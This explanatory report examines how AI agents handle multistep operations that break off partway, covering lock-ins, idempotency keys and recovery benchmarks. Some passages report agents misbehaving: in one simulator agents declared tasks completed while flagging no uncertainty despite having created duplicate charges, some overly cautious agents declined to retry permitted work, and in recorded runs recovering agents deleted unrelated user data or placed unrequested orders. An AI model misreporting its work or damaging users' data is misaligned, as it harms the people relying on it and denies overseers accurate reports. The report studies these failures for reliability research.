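# Keeping AI agents from abandoning multistep operations half-finished

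## What a lock-in is and what a half-finished operation leaves behind

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a database, a payment service or an email account. Many of their tasks change something in the world, and some of those changes are safe only if every step happens or none does. For example, a bank transfer must not debit one account without crediting the other. A half-finished operation is a multistep change that stops partway, with some steps in effect, and leaves things in neither the old safe state nor the new one. Database engineers have dealt with such operations for decades. Agents raise the problem again because they often choose their steps as they go, across services that share no records, and because they can stop for reasons an ordinary program doesn't have, such as a change of plan.

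A lock-in is a design feature that keeps a multistep operation active until it can safely end. The term comes from the design of physical objects and desktop software, where lock-ins were meant to stop people from quitting too early.

### Norman's lock-in

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman (2013) gives the standard definition of a lock-in, which "keeps an operation active, preventing someone from prematurely stopping it." A lock-in is one of the safety devices Norman calls forcing functions, which constrain people's actions so that a failure at one stage blocks the next. Another is the interlock, which forces steps into the right order, as when a microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door. A lockout keeps people away from a danger, like the gate on a ground-floor landing that stops people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement.

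The most familiar lock-in is the message that appears when someone closes a program with unsaved work. Norman finds it so dependable that he exits without saving first, knowing the prompt will give him the option to save. Users can still leave without saving, but they have to deliberately choose to discard their work.

Pressing a "soft" off switch signals the software to quit, and the software saves open files and tidies up before the machine turns off. Norman suggested the idea for computers in 1988, according to the design website imaginari.es, and it is now the norm. His proposal also kept an ordinary power switch for special situations and in case the software failed.

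Norman later worked at Apple, where he saw why that second switch mattered. His essay *Design as Practiced* describes a committee that tried to standardise the Macintosh power switch. The Macintosh already had a soft shutdown, in which the user chose a menu command, each application ran its own clean-up procedure, and the computer switched itself off. But when the operating system crashed, no working software was left to clean up. The committee needed an emergency method that people could find but wouldn't trigger by accident. After three months and roughly ten drafts, it proposed holding down the power key for more than five seconds or pressing a switch at the back twice. Norman wasn't happy with the answer but could think of no better one under the constraints.

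Forcing functions also annoy people, and annoyed people disable them. In the 1970s, when new American cars refused to start until the front-seat occupants had buckled up, many drivers left the belts permanently buckled and didn't wear them. A lock-in that gets in the way too often can expect similar treatment. (Norman also applies the word to companies that make their products incompatible with those of competitors. That commercial lock-in is a different subject.)

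### What an agent does when it acts

Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a loop that uses a model together with tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and passes back the result. The harness also keeps the records and determines when a session ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses are designed differently. How an agent handles an interruption probably depends on the harness at least as much as on the model.

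Some tool calls only look things up. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a charge, a deleted row or a sent email. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a call as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action the agent sends, *r* is the response it gets back, and *S* and *S′* are the true states of the world before and after the call. Separating *r* from *S′* is useful because the agent sees only the response, which can be wrong or missing even when the world has changed.

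Databases protect against partial changes with two operations. A commit makes a set of changes final, and a rollback discards uncommitted changes to restore the earlier state. A tool is atomic if it either commits completely or rolls back, and never exposes a partial result. An agent's work as a whole usually isn't atomic. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Atomix* that the common software for running agents treats each step as settled as soon as the tool returns. A seven-step task then has seven separate commits but none for the whole task, so if a fault occurs partway through, the effects of the earlier steps remain.

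Three more terms recur in what follows:

- An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often the caller repeats it.
- Forward recovery means finishing the remaining steps after a failure.
- Backward recovery means undoing the steps that are already complete.

### Moving a shop in seven steps

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to move it to a new database. The agent (1) stops new orders, (2) copies the 10,000 existing orders, (3) charges the owner a $50 fee for the move, (4) points the shop to the new database, (5) deletes the old copy, (6) reopens the shop and (7) emails the owner that the move is complete. If the agent stops partway, the result for the owner depends on which steps it has completed.

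| Last completed step | What the owner is left with | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | A closed shop, with every order safe in the old database | Reopen the shop |
| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | A closed shop and two matching copies; the shop still reads the old one | Discard the new copy and reopen |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | The same closed shop, and a bill for a move that hasn't happened | The same, plus a refund |
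| 4. Point the shop to the new database | A closed shop that would run on the new database if someone opened it; the old copy still exists | Point the shop back, discard the new copy, refund, reopen |
| 5. Delete the old copy | A closed shop with a single copy of its orders | There is no old database to go back to |
| 6. Reopen the shop | A working shop, and an owner who has paid and heard nothing | Nothing needs undoing; the email is missing |
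| 7. Email the owner | A finished move | – |

The shop takes no orders from step 1 to step 5, so none of those steps is a safe stopping point, meaning a point where the operation can be left indefinitely without harm. The owner can still choose backward recovery up to step 4, though this means a refund. Step 5 is what engineers call a pivot step, after which the sensible course is to go forward and reopen the shop.

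The owner may have no way of telling which row applies. In the first five, customers see the same closed shop. The charge appears on the bank statement from step 3 onward, but that doesn't show whether the agent stopped after step 3, with the old database intact and in use, or after step 5, with that database gone. Stopping after step 6 looks harmless but can also cause trouble. An owner who never gets the email might reasonably conclude that the move failed and ask another agent to start again. The new agent would close a working shop and look for a database that the first agent had deleted.

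An agent can also stop in the middle of a step. If it stops after copying 6,000 of 10,000 orders, the new database may look normal. If whoever takes over assumes the copying is complete and continues to step 5, the deletion destroys the only copy of the other 4,000 orders.

### Crashes, timeouts and changes of course

An agent crashes when the process or machine that runs it dies. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this early in building a service for long-running agents. According to the company's *Scaling Managed Agents*, they first put the harness, the session log and the workspace where the agent runs code into a single container, a sealed-off environment on a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. Failures were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside.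 In the shop, a crash like this after step 4 would leave the owner in the situation in the table's fourth row, with no record of which row applied.

The model can also become unreachable while the harness keeps running. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, in the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, lists errors that can end an agent's turn (one stretch of work in response to a prompt), among them rate limits, an overloaded service and billing problems. A rate limit between steps 5 and 6 affects the shop much as a crash would, keeping the doors shut until somebody or something resumes the work.

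In a timeout, the agent keeps running but gets no answer to its request for the 50-dollar charge. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply got lost. In the notation above, *r* is missing and *S′* could be either of two states. This is an unknown outcome, because the agent can't tell whether it has stopped after step 2 or after step 3.

Retrying the charge can make the owner pay twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) warns that blind retries of tools with side effects duplicate writes, and notes that recovery is currently the job of the client, the side that makes the call. Some agent frameworks include automatic retries. A plugin for Google's agent development kit, for instance, retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. If a harness handled the charge this way without an idempotency key,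 and every attempt succeeded but every reply was lost, the first attempt and three retries would cost the owner 200 dollars.

In a change of course, everything still works, but the agent decides that it has done enough or its user interrupts. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. They changed the harness to compensate, then found that the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not stop early.

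Users routinely interrupt agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, with data into early 2026. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5 percent because the user had changed the requirements partway through.

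On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Most often it offered a choice between approaches (35 percent), and sometimes it requested missing credentials or access (12 percent) or approval before acting (11 percent). Anthropic counts these pauses as a safety mechanism, which seems right in general, but if Claude Code asks a question after step 5, the shop stays closed until someone answers.

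These figures suggest that changes of course are too common for designers to ignore, but they don't measure how many of the interruptions left anything half-finished. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and plenty of coding work can stop anywhere without harm.

### Why the lock-in has to bind the operation

A save-before-exit prompt works only when someone tries to leave a running program and reads the prompt. It doesn't help in a crash, because the program has stopped, or in a timeout, because nobody is trying to leave.

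Web browsers show this limit. A web page can ask the browser to warn users about unsaved changes when they navigate away. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating the unload event* (2023) calls this warning unreliable because it doesn't appear if the system kills a tab in the background. It recommends saving earlier and treating the moment when the page disappears from view as the last dependable chance to save.

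Claude Code has a close equivalent in hooks, which are checks that developers can attach to events in a session. The Stop event fires when the model finishes responding, so a check placed there could catch an agent that says it is done while the shop is still closed. That makes it a reasonable lock-in against an agent that quits early. But a turn that ends in an API error fires a separate event, StopFailure, so the check would miss it. Anthropic stated in a 2025 version of the documentation that the Stop hook didn't run after a user's interrupt either. And if the whole process dies, no hook runs, because the harness that runs the hooks dies with it.

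Checking after each tool call doesn't prevent half-finished operations. Anthropic cautions that by the time a hook runs after a call, the tool's file changes, commands and network requests have already taken effect. A hook that runs before a call can block a bad step 5, but it can't make the agent carry out a missing step 6.

Asking a person to confirm also has a weakness, because the person may not be watching. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, and it may well be, but it also means that in many sessions no one is checking each step.

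Norman defines a lock-in as a device that keeps an operation active and prevents someone from stopping it. If a person at a desk is doing the work, the operation stays active as long as the person doesn't quit. An agent's operation can also be lost when its process dies, even if software forbids the agent to quit. So the lock-in has to apply to the operation itself, through something that outlasts the agent. That might be a database that makes no change final until all of them are ready, or a record, stored outside the agent, of which steps are complete and which remain, together with another process that acts on it. If the agent crashed after step 5, the record would still list the old copy as deleted and the shop as closed, and the other process could reopen the shop and send the email.

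## Finding out whether a step took effect after a timeout

In step 3 of the shop's move, the agent asks a payment service to charge the owner 50 dollars and gets no reply. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five things that can happen to a request like this. The table applies them to the charge. In the partial execution case, the agent has instead sent the 50-dollar charge and a second small charge as a batch.

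| What happened | What the agent gets back | What an immediate look-up shows | What a plain retry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge never ran | A timeout | No charge | The owner pays once, as intended |
| The charge ran, but the reply got lost | A timeout | The charge | The owner pays twice |
| The request is still in flight | A timeout | No charge yet | The owner pays twice once the first request lands |
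| Only part of the batch ran | A timeout | Some of the charges | The owner pays twice for that part |
| The charge ran twice | An ordinary success message | Two charges | The agent has no reason to retry; the owner has already paid twice |

If only the reply was lost, the agent can see that the charge went through by looking up the owner's charges. If the request is still in flight, perhaps waiting in a queue, the agent gets a timeout and then an empty list, just as it would if the charge had never run. A charge can also run twice without warning, because some message systems redeliver a request when they can't confirm it arrived, and the agent receives only a success message.

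*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that a client can easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. It is harder to perform the action exactly once, which is what the owner wants for the fee.

Some steps are safe to repeat without this care. Shopify's *idempotent requests* notes that requests to update or delete something are generally idempotent already, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. In the shop's move, the agent can safely repeat a request to close the shop, point it to the new database, delete the old copy or reopen the shop, but it can't safely repeat the charge or the email. Copying the orders is safe to repeat if the database overwrites any order with the same number, but not if it adds a new row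 each time.

### Looking before trying again

The obvious remedy is a read-back, a query that checks whether the write took effect. The agent looks for the charge and resends the request only if the charge is missing. The query has to find this particular charge, since the owner may have paid another 50-dollar bill that week. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe's manual, recommends attaching the caller's own identifier to each new object, which makes such a search reliable.

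*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds this routine into a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code between the model and its tools. When it's unclear whether a call took effect, the wrapper pauses, then runs a check written for that kind of action that tests for the whole intended result. For an invoice, the check confirms that a row exists with the right number and amount, because a partial write can leave fields missing.

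The check returns true, false or unknown:

- If it returns true, the wrapper reports success without sending anything.
- If it returns false, the wrapper sends the call again with the same idempotency key.
- If it returns unknown, the wrapper checks again until it runs out of attempts, and then reports failure.

Reporting failure in the last case seems like a mistake, because the charge may have gone through and the report could lead someone to start again.

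The wrapper's developers tested it in a simulator, using one of Google's smaller models on two tasks: activating a customer account with a single welcome message, and recording an invoice. They ran 300 trials at three fault levels. At the highest level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. These drops are large, but they are measured against a weak baseline, an agent instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

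A separate test on the customer task compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries did slightly better. It created duplicates in about 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for the full wrapper, and completed the task in about 80 percent, compared with 72 percent. The difference may be noise, but each retry does create another chance to duplicate something.

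Stronger models seem to benefit little from such a wrapper. Li reproduced it for four newer models and measured the share of episodes that finished with every action done exactly once. The share changed by no more than one percentage point for the three strongest models, because they already checked whether a step had taken effect before retrying it. For the weakest model, it rose from 59 to 62 percent.

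Read-backs can also be out of date, because many services answer queries from copies that lag a little behind the real state. Li looked at cases in which only the reply was lost and the agent checked before resending. Agents created duplicates in 13.4 percent of these cases when the read-back could lag, and in 0.8 percent when it was always current.

### Why looking isn't enough

A better look-up doesn't help if the request hasn't taken effect yet. Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can guarantee exactly-once execution when a request may stay in flight for an unknown time.

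Suppose the payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the agent's policy guarantees that the charge will complete within ten minutes if the first request never ran. Only a second request can complete the charge then, so the agent must send one within ten minutes.

Suppose the first request is stuck in a queue and will go through after twenty minutes. Until then, the agent sees the same timeout and empty list as before. A policy that depends only on what the agent sees has to act the same way, so it sends the second request within ten minutes. The first request then goes through too, and the owner pays twice.

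Suppose the policy completes the job within time *T* and the look-up lags by λ. Any request that stays in flight for longer than *T* + λ always produces a duplicate. A more patient agent has a larger *T*, which raises this threshold but does not remove it.

The proof assumes that the policy always finishes the job. An agent can avoid the duplicate by not resending, but then the charge sometimes never happens. It can avoid the duplicate and still finish the job if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the agent sends it. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ, check once and trust the result. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

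### Sending the same key again

With an idempotency key, the agent can retry a charge that timed out without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. Before the first attempt, the agent or its harness creates a long random string to use as the key and stores it outside the process, so that the key survives a crash between making the call and recording it. The agent sends the key with the charge, and if the charge times out, it sends the same request with the same key.

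According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, once Stripe starts carrying out a request, it saves the response under that key. If the first charge went through, a repeat returns the saved response without charging again. If the first request never arrived, the repeat creates the charge. If the first request is still running, Stripe returns a conflict error, and the caller should wait and try again with the same key. Stripe also compares the details of the two requests, so a caller who reuses the key for a different amount gets an error.

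Li proves that this is enough if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result when a request is repeated, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent that keeps resending with the same key until it gets an answer will then complete the work exactly once in all five situations in the table. At most one copy of the request can take effect because all copies carry the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps resending until it hears back.

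Real services can fall short of these conditions. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulates a service that checks each key when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it. The first request passes the check and stalls. The retry arrives, also passes, and creates a charge. The first request then resumes and creates another, because the service doesn't check the key again. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the key when it accepts the request.

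Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface and may then delete them, after which a repeated request counts as a new charge. The second version has a 30-day window. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. An agent that loses access to its model for an hour could retry with the right key and still charge the owner twice.

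Retrying with the same idempotency key doesn't always show whether a step took effect. If a request to version 1 of Stripe's API fails with a general server error, the API returns the same saved error for every retry with that key, even though the charge may exist. Stripe advises callers to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the charge.

The client can also break the protection. If the first request carried no key, adding one to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't connect the two requests. It also can't connect them if the retry carries a new key, which models sometimes generate. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which this happened in 29 of 66 recoveries.

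Calculating the key from the request can also give a retry a different key from the original attempt. The verify-before-retry wrapper derives its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a block of time. If a retry falls into the next block, or another agent takes over, the same charge gets a different key. Using a random string as the key and storing it with the operation avoids both problems.

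The web standard for these keys isn't finished yet. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose one in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, which was still a draft in October 2026. They list Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the companies that already use a header of that name, while PayPal and Square use other names for the same idea. They also warn that a client can't assume a service will honour a key unless the service documents that it will, since some services may ignore keys.

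### The LIMBO experiments

Li built a simulator called LIMBO to find out how much depends on the model, the harness and the tool contract, meaning the behavior a tool guarantees to its caller. Its six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out 12 kinds of office task, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance team. Li injected 12 types of fault and graded each run against a ledger of what had taken effect.

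The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most used a minimal harness, and some used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. In the original setup, 11 kinds of write would create a duplicate if repeated, and only two of them accepted an idempotency key.

In LIMBO, when only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether it had taken effect before retrying. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18 percent of lost-reply episodes. *UndoBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, reports that blind retries duplicated the action in all 400 runs on tasks with neither keys nor a database rule against duplicates.

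The same six models created duplicates in 56 percent of episodes when the request was still in flight, and in 74 percent when the network delivered the request twice. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending an in-flight request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the look-up's documented lag, counting from the error, but that lag doesn't indicate when the original request will land.

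The eight models with complete results all scored 74 or 75 percent on requests delivered twice. An agent can prevent this kind of duplicate only by sending a key in advance, so the score depends almost entirely on which services accept one. Li's statistical breakdown is consistent with this, since differences between models account for 53 percent of the explained variation for faults that a look-up can resolve, while the tool contract accounts for 81 percent for the other faults.

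Li then changed the simulated services so that every write that needed a key accepted one. Without further prompting, agents attached keys in 98 percent of the faulted episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The table gives the results for the four models compared. The lost-reply figure is higher than 0.5 percent because one of the models is weaker.

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys on every write |
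|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action ran | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Part of a batch ran | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried an in-flight request with its original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate.

The choice of harness hardly mattered, with duplicate rates ranging from 26 to 30 percent across the minimal harness and the three production ones. But when Li added a layer that silently retried failed calls, as many software libraries do, the share of episodes with everything done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. The models couldn't prevent these duplicates, because the layer retried the call before they saw an error.

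Li deliberately caused a fault at a chosen call, so these percentages aren't failure rates for agents in everyday use. The 56 percent figure is the share of in-flight requests that ended in a duplicate, not the share of all writes. A simulator can't show how often real payment or email services leave requests in flight, how long those requests stay in flight, or whether the services enforce keys as documented. The finding that a look-up can't reveal a request still in flight is more certain because it follows from the proof.

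### What waiting costs

Li also tested waiting as a substitute for keys. A software layer delayed each retry for a set time, then checked and resent the request only if the action was still missing. In one version of the test, every in-flight request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and followed a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most were fairly short but a few were very long.

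The table gives the share of episodes with everything done exactly once, followed by the average length of an episode in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Every delay is 90 seconds | Delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
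| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known. A two-minute wait did better than keys, because agents sometimes forgot to send a key with the first request. With variable delays, an hour's wait made episodes last about 50 minutes on average and still did worse than keys. An ideal policy Li tried, which knew when each request would take effect, reached 99 percent but needed an average of 19.5 minutes.

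The harm done by waiting depends on what else is on hold. The shop is closed during step 3, so an hour spent checking whether a 50-dollar charge went through is an hour without orders. If the payment service offers no keys, it would be better to take the fee before closing the shop or after reopening it.

### When a retry is justified

If a charge request happened to fail, an agent can resend it without good reason and still avoid a double charge. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) therefore judge the decision to retry separately from its result. They count a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key creates nothing new, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A look-up that finds no charge doesn't prove either condition.

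Liu and colleagues gave models a single decision to make after a timeout, in four simulated software tasks. In the test of keys, the instructions explained the rules and supplied the original key. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused that key in all 40 decisions. The researchers then added a second, invalid key to the instructions. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labelled it "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40.

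Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, made no mistakes under any of these labels, so this may be a weakness of one model. An agent's logs could easily contain keys from other operations, but there is a simple fix. The harness can store and attach the key itself, so the model never has to choose one. The study didn't test expired keys or real services.

Agents can also be too reluctant to retry. Retinraj gave two OpenAI models tasks such as sending exactly one invoice, and made the first request fail without taking effect. When the error message said only that the outcome was unknown, GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of 72 tasks and GPT-6 Luna completed 9. After Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, Sol completed all 72 and Luna 70. The models had apparently taken the original instruction as a limit on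 attempts.

Omitting the instruction doesn't solve the problem. When Li removed the request to do everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a look-up could resolve. The agents in LIMBO also completed 99 percent of tasks in which the first request had demonstrably never run, so the phrase doesn't always stop models from acting. For the shop, "make sure that exactly one 50-dollar charge exists at the end" would probably be safer than "charge the owner exactly once".

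### Asking a person

If the service accepts no idempotency keys and publishes no time limit, the agent can ask someone who can see more than it can. Stripe similarly advises customers to contact support before repeating a charge if they still can't establish what happened to the first one.

Agents in LIMBO could call a simulated operator, who looked up the truth and replied after 15 minutes. On a simulated social media platform with no way to look up posts, the strongest models called the operator in 87 percent of the faulty episodes and created duplicates in 13 percent. For writes they could look up but not protect with a key, they created duplicates in about 30 percent, because they trusted an empty list instead of asking the operator. LIMBO's operator always told the truth, so real operators may do worse.

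A safety feature can also discourage a model from asking the operator. Li tried a guard that checked before each retry and told the model it would do so, but the guard's check couldn't detect requests in flight either. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol called the operator in 3 percent of in-flight episodes, down from 12 percent, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent.

People can also step in afterwards, but only if they know there is something to check. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain, although the report form had a space for this. An agent that can't find out whether the shop's charge went through could still finish the move, reopen the shop and tell the owner about the uncertainty. The owner could then check the bank statement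 before anybody tries to charge the fee again.

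## What agents do after an operation breaks off partway

When a sequence of steps stops in the middle, the agent has to work out the outcome of any uncertain call and what the earlier steps left behind, then decide whether to continue or undo them. *UndoBench*, a set of 36 business software tasks built by Sah and colleagues, distinguishes five points at which a fault can interrupt a change. The table shows where each one would fall in the shop's move. The last row involves a compensating action, a new action that counteracts a finished one, such as a refund for a charge.

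| Where the fault falls | Example from the shop | What a careless restart does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The connection fails before the copy request reaches the new database | No harm: the copying simply starts |
| During the change | Copying breaks off after 6,000 of 10,000 orders | Copies 6,000 orders twice, or treats the copy as complete |
| After the change, before the reply | The charge goes through, but the confirmation gets lost | Charges the owner again |
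| After the reply, before the record is saved | The agent receives the confirmation, then crashes before writing it down | A new agent finds no charge in the record and charges the owner again |
| During compensation | The owner cancels after step 4, and the connection fails while the agent is sending the refund | Refunds the owner twice, or not at all |

### The same fault at different moments

Sah and colleagues ran each task twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that couldn't do the task even without a fault from agents that could do it but couldn't recover. A run counted as recovered only if it reached its goal with every required effect in place exactly once.

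The main experiment used 12 of the tasks and 2,880 pairs of runs, and the fault was always a lost reply. Agents completed 83.54 percent of the normal runs. They recovered from the fault in only 46.72 percent of the tasks they had shown they could do. With blind retries, 53.33 percent of trials ended with a duplicate.

Those results come from two small Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Two newer models recovered less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 80.69 percent of normal runs and GLM-5.2 completed 77.71 percent, but with blind retries they recovered in about 21 and 22 percent of the tasks they could do, compared with 43 percent for the Llama models. Duplicates appeared in 66 percent of Gemini's trials and 51 percent of GLM's.

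This probably reflects the retry policy more than the models. Blind retry resent a call up to three times after any error, whichever model was in use. When strong models in the LIMBO experiments could choose how to respond to a lost reply, they nearly always checked before retrying.

Idempotency keys raised the two newer models' recovery rate only from 21 to 33 percent, because three of the twelve services supported them. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services support keys, recovery reached 97 percent, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid responses that the model's provider returned before the agent had called any tool.

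Keys solve the problem of a lost reply if the service supports them, but not the problem of a change that stops halfway. Sah and colleagues compared four recovery methods on four tasks that could be interrupted at any of three points, again using the two newer models. The table shows the share of runs that recovered, counting only tasks the agent could do.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before the reply |
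|---|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A key identifies a single call, so it can't repair a task that has stopped between two states. The next call then starts from a state that neither the agent nor the service expected. Li proved that keys are enough, provided that the service resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. In these four tasks, the services did not do this with standard keys.

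Checking first helped on only one of the four tasks, launching a new version of a cloud service and switching traffic to it. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent went on to switch the traffic and recovered in all 80 trials. In a software release task, the interrupted command had left a lock file that made later commands fail. In a file-copying task, the check didn't show the half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again.

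The fourth task, the closest to the shop's move, is a schema migration (a change to the layout of a database's tables) followed by an entry in an audit log. In the main experiment, where only the reply got lost, blind retries recovered 52 percent of the migrations that the Llama models could do. They caused no duplicates, because the database rejected a second attempt at the same change. When the fault occurred during the migration, no method recovered in any trial, and each produced duplicates in more than 90 percent of trials. The interruption had left a partly created table that didn't match the database's catalog of its tables, so checking the catalog didn't help.

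Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent that can see the state also needs a permitted way to repair it. If the shop's agent learns that 6,000 orders have arrived, it still needs a tool that can continue from order 6,001 or discard the partial copy.

Test results also somewhat overstate how well checking after a lost reply works. In a later test on the original twelve tasks, agents using this method recovered every time on the eleven they could do at all. But on seven of those, they had nothing to look up and simply didn't resend the request. Not resending was always right in this test because the change had always taken effect. If the request itself had been lost, not resending would have left the work undone.

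Two rows of the first table remain untested. The software behind *UndoBench* can't faithfully simulate a crash after the reply but before the record is saved, and Sah and colleagues haven't yet tested faults during compensation.

### Failures in ordinary runs

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs of AppWorld to see how often agents do damage when faults arise on their own, which tests with injected faults can't show. AppWorld simulates everyday applications such as shopping, email and payments, and agents act in it by writing short blocks of code. One block might add an item to a cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails because of a programming mistake, the item and the address are already in the database. The agent gets an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again.

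In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one write. In 70.6 percent of these cases, the agent issued the same writes again.

Since some writes are safe to repeat, the researchers measured harm separately. They drew 200 cases, half from models released before 2025 and half from those released in 2025 or 2026. They replayed each run and compared the database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. Two language models independently judged whether the agent had made a change that the task didn't allow. One author then reviewed the disagreements and every case labelled harmful.

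The database confirmed that part of the block had taken effect in 145 cases, and the outcome could be determined in 143 of them. In 30 of those 143, the agent's recovery did harm. Older models account for far more than half of the recorded failures, so Trofimov and Novikov weighted older and newer models accordingly. They estimate that 24.6 percent of confirmed partial executions lead to a harmful recovery, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4 percent.

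None of the 30 agents repaired the damage by the end of the run. Other research suggests this is typical. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that in long runs whose outcome depended on a single first mistake, the agent never recovered in 69.5 percent and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 percent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Something flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had made the old one fail.

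Duplicates accounted for 20 of the 30 cases of harm in the AppWorld runs. In four cases the agent destroyed something unrelated to the failed block, such as the contents of a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. In the other six it made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for or saving the text of a message as a street address.

This mix matters for monitoring. Trofimov and Novikov tried a simple alarm that goes off when the first block after a failure repeats a completed call. It was rarely wrong when it went off, and it caught 75 percent of the duplications. But it missed 59 percent of all harm, because a first-time deletion or a wrong order repeats nothing. Among the models from 2025 and 2026, it missed 85 percent. (These shares also count 21 harmful recoveries in which the database couldn't confirm that the failed block had changed anything.)

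The estimate of one in four comes from a narrow set of cases. The shopping application accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases, partly because the database comparison covered files, mail and payments less fully. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 cases with a known outcome, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026. Trofimov and Novikov also don't claim that the interruption caused all the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product even when nothing fails.

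### Recognizing an operation in rewritten code

A harness that resends an identical request can easily attach the original idempotency key. When the agent has rewritten its code, someone or something has to decide which of the new calls repeat old operations, and a stored random key doesn't contain the information needed to match them.

Trofimov and Novikov first left the decision to the model. They selected 17 cases, ten of which had originally ended in harm, and let gpt-oss-20b take over just after the failed block. A wrapper around the tools let the model attach an idempotency key to each write.

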